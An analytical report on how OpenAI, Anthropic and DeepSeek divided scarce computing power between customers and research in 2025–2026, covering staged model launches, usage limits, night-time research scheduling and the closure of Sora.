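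The sceptics have a better argument based on the profit margin. At a 52% margin, a $20 subscription would have cost OpenAI about $9.60 a month in computing, if such subscriptions were typical of its paid products. If subscribers had then moved a tenth of their use to GPT-4.5, with the 15-fold difference assumed earlier, the cost would have risen to about $23. OpenAI would have lost money on each subscriber, however many chips it had. It could have limited their use of the model, but the potential loss gave it a reason to exclude them entirely.

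But that reason was just as strong on 5 March, and by then OpenAI had let them in. The main change due in those six days was in the number of chips. This favours Altman's explanation, although six days of exclusivity might have been enough for marketing purposes, since interest in a new model is usually highest at the start.

The order of access also somewhat weakens the sceptics' case. Enterprise customers, who include some of OpenAI's biggest spenders, were due to get GPT-4.5 a week after people paying $20 a month. OpenAI may have had practical reasons for the delay, such as giving administrators time to prepare, but a company that simply wanted to reward spending wouldn't have chosen this order.

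GPT-5 is probably the best evidence that OpenAI didn't stage access purely to sell subscriptions. It was more eagerly awaited than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could have used it to sell many expensive subscriptions. Instead, OpenAI offered it to nearly everyone, including free users. OpenAI also charged developers much less for GPT-5, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. A company that stages releases because it is short of chips would hold back the model that needs more of them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

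However, 9to5Mac observed that OpenAI usually started its launches with its highest-paying subscribers. That looks like a habit, which OpenAI could have followed without a chip shortage, though it may have been short of chips at those launches too.

OpenAI has records that could show whether the shortage was real. If many of its serving chips were idle on 27 February, or if the new ones had been running for weeks before Plus subscribers got access, the shortage would look like an excuse. If Pro subscribers were also overloading the model in the first week, Altman's account would be much stronger. The number of people who upgraded to Pro during the wait would show how much the exclusivity was worth. Without those records, it seems most likely that the shortage was real and that OpenAI chose who had to wait largely for commercial reasons.

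### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

A launch in 2026 partly tests the pattern. GPT-5.6, released earlier that year, can't be used as a test because, as Lawfare reported, OpenAI initially limited it at the US government's request.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users and to developers "over the coming days", but not to free users. Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on the first day, filled OpenAI employees' posts with complaints (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). Altman apologised the next day.

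This time OpenAI publicly attributed its caution to safety. Two days before the launch, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already slowed the release to do more testing, according to Axios.

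A chip shortage probably didn't cause the wait for Astra, although chips were still scarce. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman described OpenAI as "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune its products, including the video generator Sora. But the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) that OpenAI offered paying users a usage reset, which gives them a fresh allowance, for each day without access from 4 September. OpenAI was therefore promising more computing to the people it was keeping out, which would have been unwise if it had run out of chips.

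The wait was also short. Altman had opened Astra to all paying tiers by the evening of 4 September in the United States (the morning of 5 September in Beijing), so subscribers paying $200 a month can't have had it more than about a day before those paying $20.

Only part of the 2025 pattern held. Paying customers still got access before free users, but the highest-paying individuals no longer got a week of exclusive access. OpenAI instead limited the load by counting use of Astra towards each subscription's existing allowance, and people who wanted more could buy credits. Developers paid $10 per million input tokens for Astra, less than a seventh of GPT-4.5's price, and $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's price.

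OpenAI continued in the same direction in November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the two new models as needing fewer output tokens, so that customers could get more done within their limits. Since September, the company had focused much of its attention on offering top-level performance for less money, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The less computing a model needs, the more easily a company can give all paying customers access at once and ration use through their allowances.

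## Anthropic's usage limits and its minimum for model development, 2025–2026

Anthropic was restricting subscribers' usage allowances more than a year before OpenAI did the same with Astra. It announced a weekly cap in July 2025, and in March 2026 it reduced how much people could use its service during the busiest hours. In May 2026, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development even when this makes customers harder to serve. Nobody at the company has linked a particular limit to a particular training run, so it is unclear whether Anthropic limited its users to protect training.

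### The weekly cap of August 2025

Anthropic's subscribers already had a usage allowance that refilled every five hours. In July 2025, the company told them by email that from 28 August they would also have two weekly limits, one on all use and one on Opus 4, its largest model at the time. Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of users. The Hacker News user thebestmoshe posted the full email in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*.

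Anthropic blamed the growth of Claude Code and the behaviour of some customers. A few broke its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. Others ran Claude around the clock in the background, which was allowed but used a lot of chips. Anthropic wrote that all this was "impacting system capacity for all" and acknowledged recent problems with reliability and performance, but it didn't mention research or training.

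Anthropic did not disclose the exact limits but gave the range of hours that most people on each plan could expect. The email that thebestmoshe posted covers the cheaper of the two Max plans, and VentureBeat gives the figures for the more expensive one.

| Plan | Monthly price | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Opus 4, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 24–40 |

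A week has 168 hours, so nobody could use 240 hours of Sonnet in a week with one copy of Claude Code. The top plan's allowance was enough to run between one and three copies nonstop, so it would hardly have stopped the round-the-clock use Anthropic complained about unless people were running several copies at once. The Opus limit was much tighter, at no more than the hours in an ordinary working week. It probably mainly pushed long background jobs from Opus to Sonnet, the cheaper model.

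Anthropic's $200 plan cost twice as much as its $100 plan, and the plans' names suggest four times the use. But it included only about 1.7 times as many hours of Sonnet and between 1.1 and 1.6 times as many of Opus. OpenAI had given its $200 subscribers access first when it was short of chips for GPT-4.5, whereas Anthropic's $200 subscribers had the most to lose from its limits.

One of them, commenting under the email, estimated that they had used about $1,800 worth of Claude that month at developer prices. They worked with Opus for about 20 hours a week, less than the new limit. The figure comes from one person and includes whatever profit Anthropic makes at developer prices, but it helps explain why a company would worry about a few heavy users. If the heaviest 5% accounted for half of all subscribers' computing, and the cap cut their use by a third, it would free about 17% of subscribers'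 computing.

VentureBeat reported that subscribers who reached the cap could keep working if they paid developer rates. So Anthropic had chips for anyone willing to pay by the token, and the cap was at least partly about money. Money and limited chip supply are hard to separate as motives when chips are scarce, because computing power used by a flat-fee subscriber can't be sold to a developer at full price.

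### Peak hours, March 2026

Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and Claude became less reliable as its servers failed to keep up, according to The Information. The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) attributes the surge to new products, Super Bowl commercials and a feud with the US Department of Defense. People signed up for Claude after OpenAI made a deal with the department.

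Anthropic first tried to persuade people to use Claude outside the hours of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled the five-hour usage allowance outside those hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The extra use didn't count towards the weekly limits.

On 26 March, before the promotion had ended, Anthropic began counting peak-hour use more heavily toward its five-hour session limits. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote on X, "To manage growing demand for Claude we're adjusting our five hour session limits" (quoted in The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours*). A five-hour allowance could now run out well before five hours had passed, but the weekly limits stayed the same. Anthropic also posted a notice on Reddit. PiunikaWeb (2026) objected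 that Anthropic had published no blog post and had explained the change only after days of unanswered complaints from users.

The restricted hours were again 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The developer Alderson (2026) explains in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Americans are starting work then while Europeans are still at their desks. Shihipar converted the hours to 1 to 7 p.m. GMT, but the promotion page correctly listed noon to 6 p.m., because American clocks had already gone forward. British clocks went forward three days after Shihipar's post, and the restricted hours then became 1 to 7 p.m. in London.

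Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, mostly on the $20 Pro plan. PiunikaWeb reported that about 2% of users on the $200 plan would notice the change. It applied to free, Pro and Max users, but not to developers who pay by the token or companies with enterprise contracts, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

Like OpenAI's queue for free users' images, the rule shifts work into quieter hours. If customers need 100 chips during the six busiest hours of the day and 60 during the other 18, the company must have 100 chips, although it uses only 70 on average. Moving a tenth of the peak work into the quieter hours would lower the need to 90 chips at the peak and raise it to about 63 the rest of the time, so the company could serve everyone with 10% fewer chips.

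If the company still has 100 chips, though, the idle ones add up to 720 chip-hours a day both before and after the change, so researchers who can work at night gain nothing. The rule does help with a job that can't stop, because 10 chips are now free all day, whereas none were free at the peak before. In practice, some people who run out at 9 a.m. will give up instead of coming back later, which does reduce total computing use. The weekly cap of 2025, by contrast, directly reduced the total that heavy users could consume.

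In April, Anthropic tightened its terms again, curbing the use of third-party agents (programs that work through long tasks with little supervision) on its flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that such agents sometimes run all day and night, and that Anthropic was pushing their users towards paying by the token. Anthropic had complained about the same kind of use the previous July.

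By then some developers suspected that Anthropic was also rationing them in secret. They accused it of quietly downgrading its Opus 4.6 model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), which describes the declines only as "perceived". A commenter under the 2025 email had also claimed that Anthropic changed its limits from day to day to manage the load. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because, although subscribers now have a dashboard showing how much of their allowance they have used, Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens the allowance contains.

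The peak-hour restriction lasted about six weeks for Pro and Max subscribers using Claude Code. Anthropic lifted it in early May, when the company leased a data centre from SpaceX.

### The floor under model development

In his podcast interview, recorded that same day, Rao described how Anthropic handles a shortage of computing power. The host mentioned that news of the SpaceX deal, which would relieve some of the shortage, had come out 15 minutes before Rao arrived.

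The host asked how Anthropic divides its compute between model development, staff use and customers, and suggested that an outsider might guess a third each. Rao didn't give the shares. According to the sozai.app transcript, he said "there's a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if that makes customers harder to serve or the company has to do "kind of unnatural things". Altman had used almost the same phrase a year earlier about OpenAI's response to demand for its image generator, but OpenAI's measures included taking compute from research.

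The machine transcript is unlikely to be wrong about the minimum, because Rao described it in ordinary words and went straight on to call it "a floor". The transcript does contain mistakes, such as "FFTs" where Rao evidently said "fiefdoms", and the notes that Invest Like the Best published with the episode don't mention the minimum. The evidence for daily meetings about compute is a little weaker. The notes mention them, but in the conversation the host spoke of a daily meeting "at one point", and Rao said only that "we meet a lot".

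Rao justified the minimum for model development by the revenue that better models bring in, especially from businesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That expectation would also give Anthropic good reason to protect computing power for research when user demand is high.

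Teams make their cases for compute above the minimum for model development, and the group compares the likely returns. Rao also ranked the three uses of compute when he explained how Anthropic plans its purchases, calling staying at the frontier "the most important thing", followed by serving customers and then having enough compute for staff. He didn't mention a minimum for staff use, so that would be an obvious source of chips in an emergency.

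The minimum for model development may also be large. As a rough indication, Rao said the chips staff use could bring in "billions of dollars", when Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $30 billion. If those chips could have earned $3 billion, staff use was about a tenth as large as all paying customers' use, and if $9 billion, nearly a third. Rao gave no example of the company cutting staff off to serve customers.

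Rao didn't say whether the minimum is a fixed number of chips or a share of the total, a difference that matters at a company growing this fast. If a lab with 100 chips and a minimum of 40 expands to 400 chips, a fixed minimum still protects only 40, while a minimum of 40% protects 160. Rao's word "level" sounds more like an amount than a share, but that is weak evidence. He also didn't say when Anthropic adopted the rule or whether it has ever been down to the minimum. Outsiders can't check that the company follows the rule, and the claim appeals to researchers and investors.

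Serving users took an estimated less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which suggests that research usually got far more than a modest minimum would guarantee. Either the minimum is very high, or Anthropic gave research much more than the minimum while limiting subscribers' usage.

### Moving chips within a day

A minimum for model development matters only if the company can move the chips above it to other work. Rao said that Anthropic uses all three of its chip types for model development, staff and customers. A hypothetical lab might have 30 Trainium chips, 40 TPUs and 30 GPUs. If its software can only serve customers on Trainium and only train on TPUs, while GPUs can do both, it can give customers between 30 and 60 chips. It could not meet a surge in demand that needs 70, even if its researchers were willing to give up some TPUs. If every chip can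 do every job and the minimum is 25, the lab can give customers up to 75.

Rao also said that Anthropic tries to use each generation of chip for the work it does best. A chip that changes jobs may still end up doing work it is less suited to. If a chip trains at 70% of the speed of the one it replaces, researchers need 143 of them to make up for the loss of 100. So even a lab with very flexible software would prefer to leave some chips where they are.

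When the host asked what investors find hardest to understand about Anthropic, Rao said the company can use a chip for inference in the morning and for model development that afternoon or evening. He said a factory or an ordinary software company can't do this because its researchers can't become part of the cost of its products. His "relatively short time horizon" is therefore a matter of hours for at least some chips. He didn't say how many chips switch or how often.

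Rao's description of the first quarter suggests that flexibility mattered a good deal. He said Anthropic hadn't added "a bunch of new compute" in those months, since deliveries follow a schedule the company might have set a year before. Its annualised revenue still more than tripled. Based on the spending figures, its compute bill rose by a little under 40% from the previous quarter.

Anthropic must have found most of the capacity for those new customers in chips it already had. Engineers made the models more efficient, and subscribers ran into usage limits. Anthropic probably also moved some chips from research or staff use to serving customers, but Rao didn't say so, and revenue alone doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

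### Training around the peak

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours "to reduce costs", citing only one unnamed source "familiar with the matter". Rao's remark about mornings and evenings makes the report much easier to believe. The peak ends at 11 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, so chips that had served customers in the morning would be free for research in the afternoon.

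The saving the source cited comes from leasing fewer chips, because a leased chip costs the same whatever time of day the company trains on it. In the earlier example, customers need 100 chips at the peak and 60 at other times. Suppose researchers need 720 chip-hours a day, or 30 chips running constantly. With separate fleets, the company must pay for 130 chips. If researchers use the customers' idle chips, the company needs only 100 and saves 23%.

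Anthropic probably does not stop its largest training runs every morning. Pausing for six hours each weekday would take up 30 of the week's 168 hours, so a 90-day run would take about 110 days. A company whose first priority is staying at the frontier would hardly accept that delay. The source may have been using "training" loosely, to include small experiments and reinforcement learning, which are easier to interrupt.

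On this schedule, Anthropic shifts computing power from research to customers at the busiest time of the day. That is compatible with Rao's minimum if research drops to the minimum in the morning and goes well above it at night, or if the minimum is an average over a week or a month. But it doesn't fit the idea that customers get only what researchers leave over.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy more chips

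Anthropic could have avoided some of the rationing by ordering more compute a year or two earlier, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was wary of buying too much. According to Axios, he said there is "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. He had signalled that he would accept losing some customers in the short term to avoid that risk.

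Small differences in growth rate soon become very large differences in revenue. Rao called the resulting range of outcomes a "cone of uncertainty" and said Anthropic looks one to two years ahead. Revenue that grows 10% a month is about 10 times as large after two years, while revenue that grows 15% a month is nearly 29 times as large. A lab that buys compute for the faster rate but grows at the slower one has to pay for almost three times as much as it needs. If it buys for the slower rate and grows at the faster one, it turns some customers away and annoys the rest, but it will probably survive.

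OpenAI had bought computing power far more aggressively than Anthropic. When Anthropic restricted peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios, which doesn't specify the limits or how long the increase would last. In April, OpenAI was courting frustrated Claude developers and presenting itself as the more reliable choice. Extra compute can evidently help a lab win over a competitor's customers, although doubling a limit takes little extra compute if few people reach it.

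Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that investors were less keen on OpenAI's shares because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had shown discipline. But Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute as OpenAI secured the best supply.

By October 2026 Anthropic was taking much bigger risks. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and expects it to need more. That is about 25 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, though revenue was still growing fast. The company had $131 billion on hand. Kahn warns that the commitments could put heavy pressure on its profit margins if demand slows, which is the danger Amodei had described. The shortage in the spring may have convinced him that buying too little compute was a worse mistake than buying too much, or he may have become more confident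 about demand.

### Whether Anthropic rationed users to protect training

In one sense, Anthropic chose research over lifting its usage limits. It could have moved every research chip to serving users and probably lifted the limits the same day. Any lab that trains a model while customers wait has made the same choice, and under Rao's rule Anthropic is committed to making it again.

People who make this accusation usually mean specifically that Anthropic imposed a limit because a training run needed the chips. There is very little evidence for that. The company attributed its limits to heavy users in July 2025 and to growing demand in March 2026. Its silence about training is weak evidence either way, because it had an obvious reason not to tell paying customers that their usage was being limited to train the next model.

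The design of the March rule is more informative. It applied only at peak hours and left the weekly totals unchanged, which is how a company would deal with too many users arriving at once. For most of the previous two weeks, Anthropic had also been giving users extra usage for free in the afternoons and evenings, when, by Rao's account, it can use chips for model development. A lab desperate for training compute probably wouldn't have done that. The best counterargument is that a large training run needs the same chips all day, so it can't use capacity that is spare only in the evening.

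Claude Mythos, Anthropic's next flagship, was the obvious candidate for such a run, but most of its training was probably over when the peak-hour rule began, since The AI Economy wrote on 28 March that Anthropic was already testing it. The Information reported that a draft blog post, which Anthropic had accidentally made public, described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model". Testing a large model and preparing to release it also require chips, and Anthropic may well have been training something else by then.

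The weekly cap fits the accusation better in one respect, because it reduced total use and could have freed chips for research at any hour. But Rao described the minimum for model development ten months after Anthropic announced the cap, and the company may not have had one in 2025. Its chips were also less interchangeable then. The biggest problem with the accusation is that Anthropic let people who reached the cap buy as much extra use as they liked, and the same use takes just as many chips away from research whether customers pay by the token or a flat fee.

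## DeepSeek, 2025: serving by day and research by night

Anthropic has described only in general terms how it gives chips to customers in busy hours and to researchers in quiet ones. DeepSeek has published node counts for the same routine. On 1 March 2025, it posted an overview of how it serves V3, its general chat model, and R1, which reasons before it answers. According to an English translation, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), load is high by day and low at night, so the company serves customers from all its nodes by day and moves some to research and training at night.

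Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the passage in slightly different English and also uses the words "all nodes". The passage is a short aside in a document about running models efficiently. DeepSeek gains something from looking thrifty, but it wasn't explaining a delay or arguing for more data centres, unlike OpenAI's executives when they talked about taking chips from research.

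### The halt to top-ups

DeepSeek wrote the overview just after a severe shortage. Demand had been overwhelming since it released R1 on 20 January, and by 6 February it was so short of servers that it had stopped selling the prepaid credit developers use to pay for requests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Developers could still spend the credit they had, according to the notice quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*.

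Halting top-ups rations computing power slowly. It limits how much developers can use in total, but a developer with $1,000 left can still spend it all in the busiest hour of the day. Its main advantage is that the company doesn't take money for a service it may be unable to provide. DeepSeek was refusing revenue from developers while it served users of its app and website for free. OpenAI made a similar choice that August, when it put free users ahead of new demand from developers.

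The halt lasted nearly three weeks. DeepSeek began selling credit again on 25 February, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Allowing AI Access Following Capacity Shortages*. A company representative warned in a WeChat group that servers would stay constrained during the daytime, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The warning came four days before the overview and is consistent with it, since a lab that already uses every available node to serve users by day can't add more during those hours, even if it has chips to spare at night.

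DeepSeek didn't say when it began the routine. If it was already switching nodes in January, the surge probably took little from research, because the nodes were already serving customers during the day. If DeepSeek began switching because of the surge, its researchers lost chips during the day in February, much as OpenAI's researchers lost chips a month later.

DeepSeek also used fewer chips by answering more slowly. It processed users' requests in large batches, which gets more work out of each chip but can make each person wait longer. Its models generated 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer took about 19 seconds, and R1 could generate thousands of tokens of reasoning first. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis found other companies offering R1 at the same price with much shorter delays, and attributed DeepSeek's trade-offs to its limited compute for inference. Because R1 was free to download,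 customers who found DeepSeek too slow could use the same model elsewhere.

### One day's node counts

DeepSeek's figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Each node held eight H800s, which are Nvidia GPUs made for the Chinese market.

| | Nodes serving V3 and R1 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 278 | 2,224 |
| Average | 226.75 | 1,814 |
| Difference | 51.25 | 410 |

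On average, then, about 51 of the nodes that served customers at the peak, or 18%, were not serving them. That comes to 9,840 chip-hours over the day.

The nightly drop must have been larger than 51 nodes, because the average includes the hours when no nodes were free. If DeepSeek used all 278 nodes for 16 hours and a smaller, constant number for the other eight, it freed 154 of them at night, more than half. If the quiet period lasted 12 hours, it freed about 103.

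The overview's other figures are consistent with the average node count. DeepSeek's models read 608 billion tokens that day and wrote 168 billion. At the published speeds of 73,700 tokens a second for reading and 14,800 for writing, that would take about 95 nodes for reading and 131 for writing, or roughly 227 in all. (The translation gives those speeds per chip, but they fit the daily totals only as speeds per node.) This checks the arithmetic more than the facts, since DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same node counts.

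DeepSeek ran these nodes in groups of four for reading prompts and 18 for writing answers, so it probably released them in groups too. The 144 chips in a writing group already exchange data constantly while serving, so researchers would have received a connected cluster rather than scattered single machines. The chips also suited research as well as serving, since DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s and served both models in the same number formats it used for training.

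The switching also made DeepSeek's finances look better. The company put its serving cost at $87,072 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and its theoretical revenue at $562,027, a profit of 545% of cost. The cost is exactly 1,814 chips × 24 hours × $2, so it leaves out the hours when nodes were doing research. If DeepSeek had used all 278 nodes to serve customers around the clock, the cost would have been $106,752 and the theoretical profit 426%. Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista noted that the company acknowledged its real revenue was "substantially lower", partly because much of the service was free.

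### What "all nodes" leaves open

DeepSeek didn't give the size of its whole fleet. "All nodes" is hard to take literally, because it would mean that DeepSeek owned about 2,224 usable H800s and stopped research on them every day at the peak. That would have interrupted any long training run each morning and left researchers with no H800s in the middle of their working day.

More likely, "all nodes" refers to a shared pool, and DeepSeek had other machines that never served customers. In that case, the 18% is a share of the pool's peak, and the share of DeepSeek's total compute was smaller. For example, if DeepSeek had 10,000 chips, an average of 410 would be about 4% of them.

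The freed time was useful but modest. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that V3 was trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, slightly fewer than were serving customers at the peak. That cluster would use 9,840 chip-hours in less than five hours. DeepSeek also did not say that researchers kept every released node busy.

DeepSeek also didn't say what research the nodes were used for. Because large training runs are hard to interrupt, the nodes were probably better suited to small experiments or to rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), losing a machine during rollouts affects only the attempt in progress on that machine, while losing one during a training step can interrupt the whole step.

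DeepSeek's later engineering suits this kind of work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a scheduler for the company's GPU cluster that can interrupt any task at any time, partly so that urgent work gets machines quickly. To keep interrupted rollouts from being lost, the software records each token as the model writes it. When the scheduler reclaims the chips, the software pauses the model and saves its working memory of the unfinished attempts, then later continues from the same token. If a machine breaks and the memory is lost, the software rebuilds it from the recorded tokens.

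Restarting unfinished attempts would be simpler, but it would distort the training. Suppose one attempt needs 10 minutes, another needs an hour, and the chips go back to serving customers after 30 minutes. The short attempt finishes, but the long one has to restart and may be interrupted again. Over many rounds, the model would be trained on too many short answers and start to favour them.

The V4 paper is good evidence that DeepSeek expects research jobs to lose their chips without warning. But it came out more than a year after the overview, and DeepSeek doesn't say in describing the scheduler that the urgent work is customers' requests.

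### Night discounts and night research

On 26 February 2025, the day after it resumed top-ups, DeepSeek began charging developers less between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reports that the price fell by half for V3 and by three quarters for R1, and that the discounts were meant to reduce spikes in demand. R1 normally cost $2.19 per million output tokens and V3 $1.10, so at night both cost about $0.55.

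A discount like this leaves less computing power for research at night, because a chip answering a discounted request at 3 a.m. can't also run an experiment. How much less depends on where the extra requests come from.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 nodes, customers use all the nodes for 16 hours a day and 45 nodes for the other eight hours, which leaves research 55 × 8 = 440 node-hours a day. A discount then leads developers to move 80 node-hours of work from day to night. If no other customers use the freed daytime capacity, research gains 80 node-hours by day to replace the 80 it loses at night, and still has 440. If waiting customers use that capacity, research is left with 360. Research also drops to 360 if the discount brings in 80 node-hours of new work at night without moving any out of the day.

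DeepSeek was probably closer to the last two cases. Its servers were still overloaded by day, so waiting customers would have filled any gap. The discount hours fell in the middle of the night in China, but in San Francisco they ran from 8:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. that winter, so American developers could get the lower price without changing their schedules. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025) predicted that developers in global markets would be among those who benefited most.

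The revenue DeepSeek gave up for research can be roughly estimated from its own figures. Its theoretical revenue works out to $12.91 per chip-hour at R1's full price, or about $3.23 at the discounted night price, still above the $2 it assumed for rent. If customers had been willing to fill all 9,840 freed chip-hours at the night price, DeepSeek would have given up about $32,000 a day by letting researchers use them. It probably gave up much less, because researchers got only the hours left over after DeepSeek had served whatever customers asked for at night. The discount suggests that DeepSeek was happy to leave researchers somewhat fewer hours.

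The published day fell within the discount's first week, so the average of 226.75 nodes reflects any extra requests that the lower prices attracted. Without the discount, slightly more nodes might have been free. DeepSeek ended the discount on 5 September 2025, according to a company post relayed in Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025).

### Research on lending machines

Engineers at other companies had studied for years how to move machines between serving and training. Companies usually built a separate cluster for each, and made the serving cluster big enough for the busiest hour. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a serving cluster of about 4,000 GPUs was nearly full at its peak but averaged only about 65% in use, while training jobs waited an average of more than 50 minutes to start. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler designed to lend the idle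 serving machines to training.

In Aryl, the serving side alone decides how many machines to lend and when to take them back, so that customers don't suffer. The training side chooses which machines to return. It first shrinks jobs that can continue on fewer machines, and if that isn't enough, it tries to pick the machines that will stop the fewest jobs. Limiting stopped jobs mattered at ByteDance because many jobs saved no checkpoints and would have lost all their progress.

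The researchers replayed 15 days of records, covering more than 50,000 jobs, in a simulator. Aryl cut the average wait by about 35% and the average time to finish a job by a third, compared with a scheduler that did no lending or resizing. A successor called Lyra achieved similar gains in 2023. But ByteDance's serving chips were much weaker than its training chips, and only about a fifth of its training jobs could run on any type of chip. DeepSeek avoided that problem by using H800s for both serving and training.

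Chatbots have made it harder to return machines from research to serving quickly enough to meet demand. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSE* that requests in one five-minute sample briefly reached more than four times their average rate, while returning a GPU from rollouts to serving took tens of seconds. Their system therefore keeps the customers' model and the model in training on the same GPU instead of switching whole GPUs between them. It gives customers priority and generates rollouts with the remaining capacity. In tests with up to 64 serving GPUs, it increased training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed number of GPUs, and serving still met its speed targets. The tests and models were small, so a lab with thousands of GPUs might not see the same gain.

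The speed of the switch affects how much GPU time a company can lend. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a week of requests to little-used models running on 1,100 GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They calculated that the company could lend about 38% of the GPU time if a sleeping model could wake within seconds, but less than 8% if it needed four minutes to restart. Their system keeps a sleeping model's weights in the server's ordinary memory, from which a large model wakes in about four seconds.

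The 38% is an upper limit, reached only if there is always other work to run and any idle chips are suitable for it. It also comes from models that many customers had deployed but seldom used. At the setting Shi and colleagues used, customer requests brought each GPU out of idle about 99 times a day, and the typical idle period lasted only about a minute.

DeepSeek had an easier problem because it served two very popular models and had one long, predictable lull each night. Even if a node took nine minutes to switch between serving and research in each direction, as in the earlier hypothetical example, it would lose 18 minutes of an eight-hour night, or less than 4%. So DeepSeek could run its routine without any of these newer techniques.

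### Prices and capacity in 2026

DeepSeek was short of chips again when it released V4 in 2026. The company warned that V4's throughput might be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship large numbers of its Ascend 950PR systems, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

In August DeepSeek brought back prices that vary with the time of day. TechNode gives the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, with half price at all other times. The midday gap suggests much of the load came from people at work. By the end of the month DeepSeek was charging the lower rate all weekend, The Standard reported, so the peak rate applied for 35 of the week's 168 hours. In 2025 developers had paid full price two-thirds of the time.

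Unlike the 2025 discount, this change raised prices. The larger V4-Pro model had cost $0.87 per million output tokens at any hour. It now cost $3.96 at peak and $1.98 off-peak, according to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. Even the off-peak price was more than twice the old one, so the change probably reduced total use as well as moving some of it outside working hours. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". It was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to want the revenue whether or not it was short of chips.

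Higher off-peak prices should leave more chips for research at night, if DeepSeek still follows the 2025 routine. Huawei's chips could complicate that, because DeepSeek can use them for research at night only if its research software runs well on them. In 2025, it could use its H800s for both research and serving.

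## The closing of Sora, March 2026: a product shut to free computing power

In March 2026, OpenAI closed its viral video generator, Sora, because it wanted the computing power for other work. It lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. A year earlier, it had taken chips from its researchers to keep a viral image generator running. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips Sora used, and published estimates of Sora's cost range from about $1 million to $15 million a day.

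### The announcement

The Sora app came out on 30 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users typed a description and got a short video, which could feature them if they had uploaded their faces. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI wrote on social media that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app". The post, quoted by AP (2026), gave no reason. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it's pulling the plug on Sora* (2026), Altman told staff in an email that the company would end every product that used its video models, including the version for developers, and would not offer video in ChatGPT.

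Disney had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands, so OpenAI lost the promised investment but had nothing to return.

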